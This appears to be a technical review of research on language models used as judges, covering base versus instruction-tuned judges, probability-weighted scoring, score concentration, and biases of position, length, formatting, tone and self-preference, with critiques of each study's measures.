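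Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Beyond the Surface* to compare two answers. They gave the base judges two worked examples, read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then swapped the answers and averaged each answer's probability over the two orders. An answer that gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second averages 0.55, so it narrowly wins. The method suits base models because the judge doesn't have to write a well-formed verdict.

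Chen and colleagues measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, in five matched pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their results therefore don't show which version of these models is the better judge overall.

### Why to average over score probabilities

The simplest way to read a score is to take the likeliest number, but this discards most of the judge's prediction. Suppose a judge gives one translation a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and gives another a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The top score is 8 for both, so the translations tie. The probability-weighted averages are 8.0 and 7.2, which separate them. In general, the averaged score is

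Σ s × p(s) ÷ Σ p(s),

where s runs over the permitted scores and p(s) is the probability of each. Dividing by the total excludes any probability that the model gave to tokens that aren't scores. If that excluded share is large, the prompt probably isn't working.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that taking the most probable score can reduce different distributions to the same number. Averaging also loses information, since a 5 given with certainty and an even split between 1 and 9 both average 5. But it keeps the slight preferences that an evaluator needs to rank similar texts.

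In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, averaging raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%.

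Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's top scores were equal for 35% of the pairs, and in those ties the answer with the higher average score was the better one 69% of the time. Using a finer scale, from 1 to 99, was less effective. Llama's top scores still tied on 24% of the pairs, and GPT-4o's tied slightly more often than on the coarser scale.

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging, because a judge puts nearly all its probability on one score after writing out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. When they scored answers by averaging, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. The smaller judges did need reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly.

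All the general-purpose judges in these tests were tuned. Base models spread their probability more widely, so they might gain more from averaging. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the most probable score.

In models that split numbers into digits, "10" starts with the same token as "1", so the probability of each score is easier to read on a scale from 0 to 9 than on one from 1 to 10. If an online service hides the token probabilities, the evaluator can sample the score several times and average the samples, which is a noisier version of the same calculation.

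### Four matched pairs on three scoring tasks

Score concentration is a judge's habit of giving the same few numbers whatever the quality of the text. Sato and colleagues call it numerical bias, and they tested whether tuning causes it by running the base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on three tasks:

- scoring translations in seven language pairs, with 1,000 translations in each
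- scoring corrections of grammatical errors, in one English and two Japanese datasets with more than 3,000 corrections each
- scoring how difficult a word is in its sentence, in nine languages

Both versions received the same instructions, with no examples, to score each text from 0 to 9. The researchers sampled ten outputs for each text at a temperature of 0.7, dropped any that weren't numbers, changed numbers below 0 to 0 and those above 9 to 9, and averaged the resulting scores.

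The measure of score concentration was kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit close together and a few lie far away. The usual formula takes each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power, averages the results and subtracts 3, so that a bell curve gets 0. If a judge gave 99% of texts an 8 and the rest a 2, the kurtosis would be about 95.

The tuned judges' scores clustered around 8. On English–German translations, the kurtosis of the scores rose after tuning from 0.27 to 128.17 for Gemma, from 0.41 to 52.92 for Mistral, from 2.53 to 21.05 for Llama and from 0.53 to 4.21 for Qwen. (One table gives Qwen's tuned value as 21.05, the same as Llama's, but two others give 4.21.) The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48.

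English–German is the most extreme case, however. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar comparisons and in 30 of the 36 on word difficulty, but in only 15 of the 28 on translation. In translation, it rose in all seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. Tuning often increases concentration, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

Kurtosis also misses some kinds of concentration. A judge that gave half the texts a 2 and half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, even though it used only two scores. On Romanian–English translations, tuned Llama's kurtosis of −1.45 may reflect two clusters of scores rather than an even spread. An evaluator should also look at a histogram of the scores.

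Sato and colleagues measured how well each version judged by correlating its scores with the human ones. The table shows the average correlation across the datasets for each task, with the base model first and the tuned model second.

| Pair | Translation | Grammar | Word difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.29 | 0.08 / 0.18 |
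| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.37 |

The tuned judge had the higher correlation in 24 of the 28 comparisons on translation and 8 of the 12 on grammar. It also did better in 33 of the 36 comparisons on word difficulty and tied in two.

All but one of the exceptions on translation and grammar fall into two groups. Base Gemma did better on four language pairs, including English–German, where its correlation was 0.33 and the tuned version's was 0.08. Those four were also the pairs where tuned Gemma's scores were most concentrated. Base Llama did better on all three grammar datasets. The remaining exception is a difference of 0.01 for Qwen.

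Among the tuned judges, those with higher kurtosis tended to correlate less well with human scores; the correlation between the two measures was −0.60 on both translation and grammar. Sato and colleagues therefore suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. But they tested only four models, and the weaker judges may simply have been less accurate and also given more concentrated scores. Concentrated scores can still rank texts well. If a judge gives its worst text 7.8 and its best 8.2, and places the others correctly in between, its scores can still correlate well with people's.

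### Whether base judges spread their scores or guess

The low kurtosis of the base judges is weak evidence that they scored evenly. The average of ten random digits from 0 to 9 roughly follows a bell curve, with a kurtosis of about −0.1, so a judge that guessed every score would also look unbiased by this measure. In 24 of the 28 translation tests, the base model's kurtosis was between −0.64 and 0.98, which is compatible with careful scoring, guessing or a mixture of the two.

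How well the base models' scores reflected quality varied by model. Base Mistral's scores on the grammar datasets had correlations of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.03 with human scores, so their spread was almost entirely noise. Base Qwen's correlation was 0.74 on Romanian–English translations, close to the tuned version's 0.78, so it was clearly responding to quality. Sato and colleagues suggest that the base models' apparent lack of bias may come from weak instruction-following.

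Their method probably also underrates the base judges. The prompt ended with "Score:", which suits a base model, but it included no examples, so the model had to infer the direction and range of the scale from the instructions. If a base model answered out of 100, scores of 40 and 85 would both have been changed to 9. Averaging ten samples also leaves more noise when a model's predictions are spread out. If half the variation in a judge's averages were sampling noise, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.42.

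The experiment shows that tuned judges of this size do better than base judges when given only instructions. It doesn't show which would do better with good examples and with probabilities read directly from the model. Testing the same four pairs that way would take little compute, and would also show whether the base judges' scores stay spread out once examples have made the scale clear.

### Three remedies for concentrated scores

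Sato and colleagues tried three ways of spreading out the tuned judges' scores, using the English–German translations and the English grammar dataset.

Raising the sampling temperature makes less likely scores more common. This made scores less concentrated, especially for the judges whose scores were most concentrated, but didn't reliably improve agreement with people. Of the four temperatures tested on translation, from 0.4 to 1.3, each model did best at its default, which was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others.

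The scores were also reweighted to match how often people give each one. If a judge gives 8 three times as often as people do, each 8 counts for a third as much in the average of the ten samples. Some human ratings are needed to estimate how often people give each score. The table shows kurtosis and correlation before and after reweighting.

| Judge | Translation: kurtosis | Translation: correlation | Grammar: kurtosis | Grammar: correlation |
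|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.17 to 47.93 | 0.081 to 0.076 | 1.03 to 2.09 | 0.428 to 0.430 |
| Mistral | 52.92 to 3.39 | 0.198 to 0.147 | 8.49 to 0.11 | 0.250 to 0.297 |
| Llama | 21.05 to 11.89 | 0.347 to 0.380 | 3.51 to 0.99 | 0.180 to 0.021 |
| Qwen | 4.21 to 2.70 | 0.375 to 0.377 | 2.20 to 8.16 | 0.369 to 0.353 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight tests, but correlation improved in only four, and two of those gains were 0.002. On grammar, reweighting spread out Llama's scores but removed nearly all their agreement with human scores. Making scores look more like human scores doesn't make them more accurate, because the judge may lack the information to tell which texts deserve lower scores.

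Changing the scale worked best. On the grammar dataset, the correlations were as follows.

| Judge | 1 to 5 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

No scale was best for every judge. Mistral improved equally on the 5-point and 100-point scales, although its kurtosis fell to 1.95 on the first and rose to 12.09 on the second. Lower concentration therefore can't be the only reason that changing the scale helps. Liu and colleagues also found that the best range varied with the combination of judge and dataset, so an evaluator has to choose it using some texts that people have scored.

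None of the remedies brought the tuned models back to the level of their base models in the cases where tuning had hurt most. Gemma's best correlation on English–German, obtained with the 100-point scale, was 0.14, compared with 0.33 for its base model. Llama's best on grammar was 0.25, compared with 0.32 for its base model. If the tuned models could still distinguish good outputs from bad and the concentration of their scores merely hid this, spreading out the scores should have closed more of these gaps.

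### Concentration in larger tuned judges

A larger model can concentrate its scores more than a smaller one. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), tuned models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B-A22B gave scores near 10 most of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B, with less than a tenth as many parameters, used most of the scale. Different prompts changed the GPT-OSS judges' scores but barely changed how they ranked the solutions (rank correlations were above 0.9).

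A judge can also rank texts reasonably well while using a narrower range of scores than people do. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings. The judges' average scores varied less than the workers' did, and a Llama judge gave nearly the same score every time. Such scores may still be usable for ranking, but an evaluator shouldn't treat an 8 from a judge as equivalent to an 8 from a worker, or use a fixed pass mark without checking it against human ratings.

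### Whether tuning creates judging skill or brings it out

Tuned judges might do better than base judges because tuning teaches them to recognise quality, or because it teaches them to report differences in quality that the base model could already detect. In the second case, a few examples in the prompt should be enough to make a base model a competent judge.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that base models have most of the skill already. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base several examples and had it answer a request, then predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 9. They measured agreement as

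(1 − average error ÷ 9)²,

where the average error is taken over the five scores. Perfect predictions get 1. The model's agreement was 0.63 on the validation questions of the dataset HelpSteer2, and 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50 on three other sets of requests. Llama-3-8B's base version did worse, at 0.50, 0.58, 0.38 and 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which is too easy a test, and it isn't clear how far Qwen beat it on every set. The agreement expected from random guessing depends on GPT-5.4's scores. If GPT-5.4 gave an answer 5 on all five qualities, uniformly random guesses would average an agreement of about 0.53, and if it gave 8 on all five, about 0.36. On the two sets where Qwen's agreement was lowest, GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence averaged about 5, so the size of Qwen's advantage over random guessing there depends on how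 widely the individual scores varied.

An evaluator could agree with GPT-5.4 considerably more than the base model did on two of the four sets without judging the answers at all. If it always predicted GPT-5.4's typical score for each quality and missed by two points on average, the agreement would be at least 0.60.

The base model's scores in the two examples that Zhang and colleagues print look like this kind of guess. In one, the base model called the AK-47 a bullpup rifle, which it isn't, and in the other it gave poor advice about a crashing program. It rated both answers 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. GPT-5.4 gave the first answer 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4, and the second 2, 2, 8, 2 and 4. The researchers chose these cases to show the base model's errors, so the cases may not be typical. But they also found that the base model predicted middling scores better than very high or low ones, as a constant guess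 near the middle would.

Their other measure has the same weakness. GPT-5.4's score was among the base model's five most likely digits 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. If GPT-5.4 used some scores more than others, a fixed list of the five it used most would also beat 50%.

Further training on 160 requests raised agreement on HelpSteer2 to 0.73. The trained model predicted extreme scores almost as well as middling ones, so it had learned to do more than predict the average score. The small number of requests suggests that the model already had much of what it needed. But in each of 15 rounds of training, it generated eight answers to every request and GPT-5.4 scored them, which provided far more feedback than 160 examples in a prompt would.

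Correlation is a better test because a constant guess doesn't correlate with anything, so Sato and colleagues' scores are stronger evidence of skill in base models, even though the prompts included no examples. Qwen2's base version had an average correlation of 0.47 on both translation and grammar, and tuning added only 0.06 and 0.02. For Mistral, tuning added 0.21 and 0.27. Either Mistral's base version had learned less about quality, or it couldn't follow the request. Including worked examples in the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

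### What training a judge adds

Studies that train models specifically to judge show how much judges can improve beyond this starting point. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages: SFT on judgements with explicit criteria, DPO to reduce the influence of features such as answer length, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison of them. They then left out each stage in turn.

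The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie". Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts for the PandaLM set.

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
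| Starting model | 54.05 | 59.93 | 59.54 |
| Without SFT | 68.74 | 63.86 | 57.86 |
| Without DPO | 70.05 | 66.11 | 59.64 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 69.45 | 63.95 | 59.69 |
| All three stages | 72.18 | 66.78 | 67.63 |

The FairJudge paper concludes that SFT provides the core judging ability because leaving it out lowered F1 the most on every test, but the figures are less decisive. Without SFT, the model still achieved about four-fifths of the full gain on PandaLM and more than half on JudgeLM. On FairJudge's own test, leaving out any one stage removed essentially the whole gain, so that result doesn't set SFT apart from the other stages.

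The ablation also can't show what a base model lacks. The researchers label the starting model "BASE", but they describe it as a general-purpose model and don't say that it lacks instruction tuning. Before any of their training, it agreed with the human annotators on 69.63% of PandaLM cases, and the full training raised this to 76.83%. Their results therefore concern improving a working judge, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied what a model can do before tuning. The two findings are compatible, because a model can have some judging skill before tuning and still benefit from training.

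Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 20,000 examples, mostly judgements written by GPT-4o, and then used DPO on another 20,000 pairs of judgements. On RewardBench, the base model scored 87.7 after fine-tuning alone, and the standard instruction-tuned version scored 87.0 without special training as a judge. Adding DPO raised the scores to 92.7 and 91.8 respectively.

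General instruction tuning and a modest amount of judging practice brought the same base model to almost the same level. This suggests that both drew on what the model had learned in pretraining, since the similarity would be surprising if either had built the skill from nothing. But Yu and colleagues didn't score the original base model with examples in its prompt, so their results don't show how much skill it started with. Training on GPT-4o's judgements may also have taught the model something new.

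The evidence suggests that tuning partly brings out judging skill that stronger base models already have. This evidence comes mainly from base Qwen's correlations with human scores, and is weaker for the other models. Tuning also adds some skill, particularly on difficult comparisons.

### Checking answers with yes or no

A judge can check a proposed fact by answering yes or no. Khalil and Mourad used the base and instruction-tuned versions of gemma-3-27b in this way to filter their systems' answers. They used AUROC to measure how well the checks separated true answers from false ones.

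The base model checked possible award winners. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, half of them true, such as "Did Barack Obama get the Nobel Peace Prize? yes". The researchers sampled its answer for each candidate eight times and used the fraction of yes answers as the candidate's score. These scores had an AUROC of 0.86 on the training questions and 0.75 on the validation questions. The system then restored names that had appeared in at least two of its 64 original samples and had received at least six yes answers out of eight. This raised the system's score on award questions by 0.027.

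The researchers gave the tuned model a statement that a candidate was one of the correct answers to a question, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first token. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.931 for award winners but only 0.450 for countries' land borders, slightly worse than chance. The regression that combined the system's evidence gave this score a separate weight for each kind of fact.

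The tuned checker's higher figure on awards doesn't show that tuning improves checking. Eight samples allow only nine different scores, which produces many ties, whereas a token probability can take almost any value. Each system also proposed its own candidates, and the base checker's main task was to recover rare names, which are probably harder to verify. The poor result on borders may be unreliable too, because both models named nearly all borders correctly and there may have been few false candidates to calculate it from.

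Still, one model's results ranged from 0.450 to 0.931 across kinds of fact, so a checker that does well on one kind may not be reliable on others. To find out which version checks facts better, a researcher would have to give both the same candidates and examples and read the probability of "yes" from each.

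## Testing a judge for bias and tracing its source

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something other than the quality of the texts, for example if it accepts a wrong sum only when the sum comes with headings and bold type. Accepting the sum because it can't do the arithmetic is an error caused by a lack of knowledge, not bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measure bias by changing one irrelevant feature of a text while keeping its quality the same.

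The benchmark JudgeBiasBench starts with pairs of answers in which people had picked the better one. A language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as extra length, and the better answer lost it. Another model checked that the better answer was still better. To test for position bias, the researchers moved the better answer from first place to second. The table covers six judges, all tuned models, and shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

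| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |

Some of these changes are noise, because a judge can also switch from a wrong verdict to a correct one. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Its net loss was 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2%, although its sensitivity to bias was 10.2% by Zhou and colleagues' measure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22%. An evaluator should therefore count changes in both directions.

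### Position

Another way to test for position bias is to show the judge the same answer twice and see which copy it prefers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) did this with five tuned judges. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first copy minus the share for the second, and it was no more than 0.04 for any judge.

This test probably understates the problem, since two identical answers are easy to recognize as a tie. Order may matter more when the answers differ. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in pairs that differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus each changed its verdict on more than 45% of the pairs.

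The usual correction is to ask for a verdict in each order and record a tie if the two disagree. Soumik tested it on MT-Bench, which includes human preferences between answers to varied requests, and on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or reference verdict.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
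|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ helped a little on MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right verdict, but hurt on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. Suppose the better answer on LLMBar is equally likely to come first or second. When a judge's verdict depends on the order, asking once gives the right answer half the time, while recording a tie is always wrong. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would then mean that its verdict depended on the order for about 22% of the pairs. If every pair must have a winner, an evaluator can instead average the judge's probabilities over the two orders, as Chen and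 colleagues did.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a test for length bias needs pairs in which the extra text adds no information. Soumik paired 50 answers with expanded versions that were nearly three times as long but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the standard error could be as large as 0.14, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no length bias.

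Soumik tested another 25 pairs, each containing a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. They can therefore detect missing content, but three of them also reward padding.

No prompt that Soumik tried reduced length bias in all five judges. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a judge to resist biases, starting from tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They used GPT-4o to write additional wrong answers for the training pairs that emphasised a biasing feature, such as length or confident wording. They first trained the model on a few examples of GPT-4o's reasoning about such pairs, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

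The 12 biases overturned 26.9% of the judge's correct verdicts before training and 10.8% after. The same training without the biased examples reduced the share to 20.7%, so the examples account for about 10 of the 16 points. The trained judge agreed with 79.7% of the reference verdicts on RewardBench, about the same as with ordinary training (80.4%).

However, the trained judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, while an unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. The alterations always added length or attractive formatting to the worse answer, so the judge could have learned to treat these as signs of a bad answer. Adding them to the better answer instead would test this.

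### Formatting and tone

To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points. Averaged over both presentation orders, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but most of the judges chose markdown much more often than the people did.

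Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered the preference for markdown to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. A longer prompt that combined reasoning, scores on five criteria and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. An evaluator who checks only agreement with people could miss a worsening bias. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, but didn't test how well this works.

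Tone can affect a judge's scores more than accuracy does. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one model's answers to the requests in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. They altered all the answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge each altered set. Changing an important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers repetitive lowered it by 8%, making them as short as possible by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%.

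The judge may have failed to detect the false statements, or detected them and given them little weight. Feuer and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a changed fact is one detail in a long answer while sarcasm runs through all of it. In either case, the benchmark score is a poor measure of whether a model's answers are true.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across the models compared, style ratings correlated with the overall verdicts at 0.999 and correctness ratings at 0.881. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the altered answers, because a judge that already favors an answer might rate its style highly for that reason.

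To measure models without a judge, the researchers assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with known answers. Judges' preferences didn't correlate with its measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. In a separate comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests with known answers. People's votes had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with the same collections. These figures are rough because they cover so few models, but they suggest that judges' scores agree less with factual tests than people's votes do.

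### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge may often pick its own answers simply because they are better. Chen and colleagues found that tuned Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of tuned Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. Three outside models together preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

In this June 2025 study, Chen and colleagues measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that the three outside models gave the same answers. To check the outside models, the researchers had people compare two Llama models' answers to 100 requests. People chose the larger model's answers 63% of the time and the outside models chose them 66% of the time, but the people and the outside models agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

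The subtraction removes the effect of quality only if the judge is competent. A judge that guesses will pick its own answers half the time. If they deserve to win a quarter of the time, it will appear to favour itself by 25 points without having any preference. Guessing may explain why the tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

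An April 2026 study avoids part of this problem by comparing only answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of 10. They paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the others in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The measure of self-preference was

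rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a designated answer when both came from other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it favoured other models' answers. Thirteen of the 20 judges reliably recognised the better of two clearly unequal answers. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral.

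The subtraction mainly corrects for inconsistency, though Yang and colleagues intend it to remove preferences for particular styles. Suppose a judge makes the same choice in both orders for 80% of the pairs written by other models. Either answer is equally likely to be the designated one, so the baseline is 0.40 whatever style the judge favors. A judge that favors bullet points and uses many of them itself will choose its own answers more often than that, even if it favors other writers' bullet points just as much. The matching on quality is also approximate, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap.

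Both studies tested ways to reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which lowered self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points for base Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 points for tuned Qwen2.5 7B.

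### Labels that tell a judge who wrote a text

A judge may also favour a text because it is told the text is its own. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues tested this with material that had no trace of a model's writing style. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as characters and events, and had each model choose 20 for a story, 30 times over. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

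Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average ratings to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost the same scores to everything, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Some individual judges still favored their own selections, while others rated their own lower.

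The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

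Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.196 points higher overall and 0.244 higher for novelty, but 0.116 lower for feasibility. These shifts are small, but they could change the order of closely matched texts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found higher confidence for answers in a model's own turn. Evaluators can avoid both effects by presenting every text without a label in a new user message.

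The judges rated identical selections under both labels, so familiar wording can't explain the effect of the labels. The experiment doesn't rule out self-preference based on style, because the selections had no writing style.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge doesn't always remove the bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do. If a judge and the model it is grading both treat a false statement as true, the judge will mark it correct.

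Two accurate models will agree on most questions by chance, so Goel and colleagues measured agreement beyond that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the simplest version of this measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.91, halfway between 0.82 and 1, would give a similarity of 0.5. The researchers' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

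The researchers compared nine tuned judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. They used multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, tuned Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

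Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Tuning may therefore make models' errors more alike, but the study didn't compare each base model with its tuned version.

### Self-preference before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues found self-preference in both base and tuned models, so tuning can't be its only source. In their most striking comparison, Llama 3.1 8B showed a self-preference of 25.6 points in its base version and 0.2 in its tuned version.

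The base model may have been the less competent judge, so this doesn't show that tuning removed a preference. The two versions appear to have judged each other's answers, and the tuned version's were generally better. If so, guessing would make the base version's weaker answers win too often, which would raise the base judge's score and lower the tuned judge's. The base judge also received two worked examples, while the tuned judge received none.

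In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama 3.1 8B and base Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The paper labels the starting figures as those of the official tuned models, but it also gives 6.1 and 7.6 for those models, so the starting figures probably belong to the base versions. If they do, official tuning lowered Llama's self-preference from 10.5 to 6.1 and raised Qwen's from 2.1 to 7.6. Whether tuning raises or lowers self-preference would then depend on how the developer tuned the model, as the effect on factual recall does.

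Chae and colleagues summarise two explanations for self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more, while Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour text they can easily predict. A base model could prefer predictable text as readily as a tuned one. Measuring how well each version of a model recognises and predicts its own answers would show which explanation fits better before and after tuning.

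### Biases that tuning reveals and pretraining shapes

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate the effects of the training stages, though it studies cognitive biases, such as anchoring, rather than biases in judging text. In the anchoring test, a model chooses an allocation with or without first being asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score, from −1 to 1, measures how far this irrelevant figure moves the answer.

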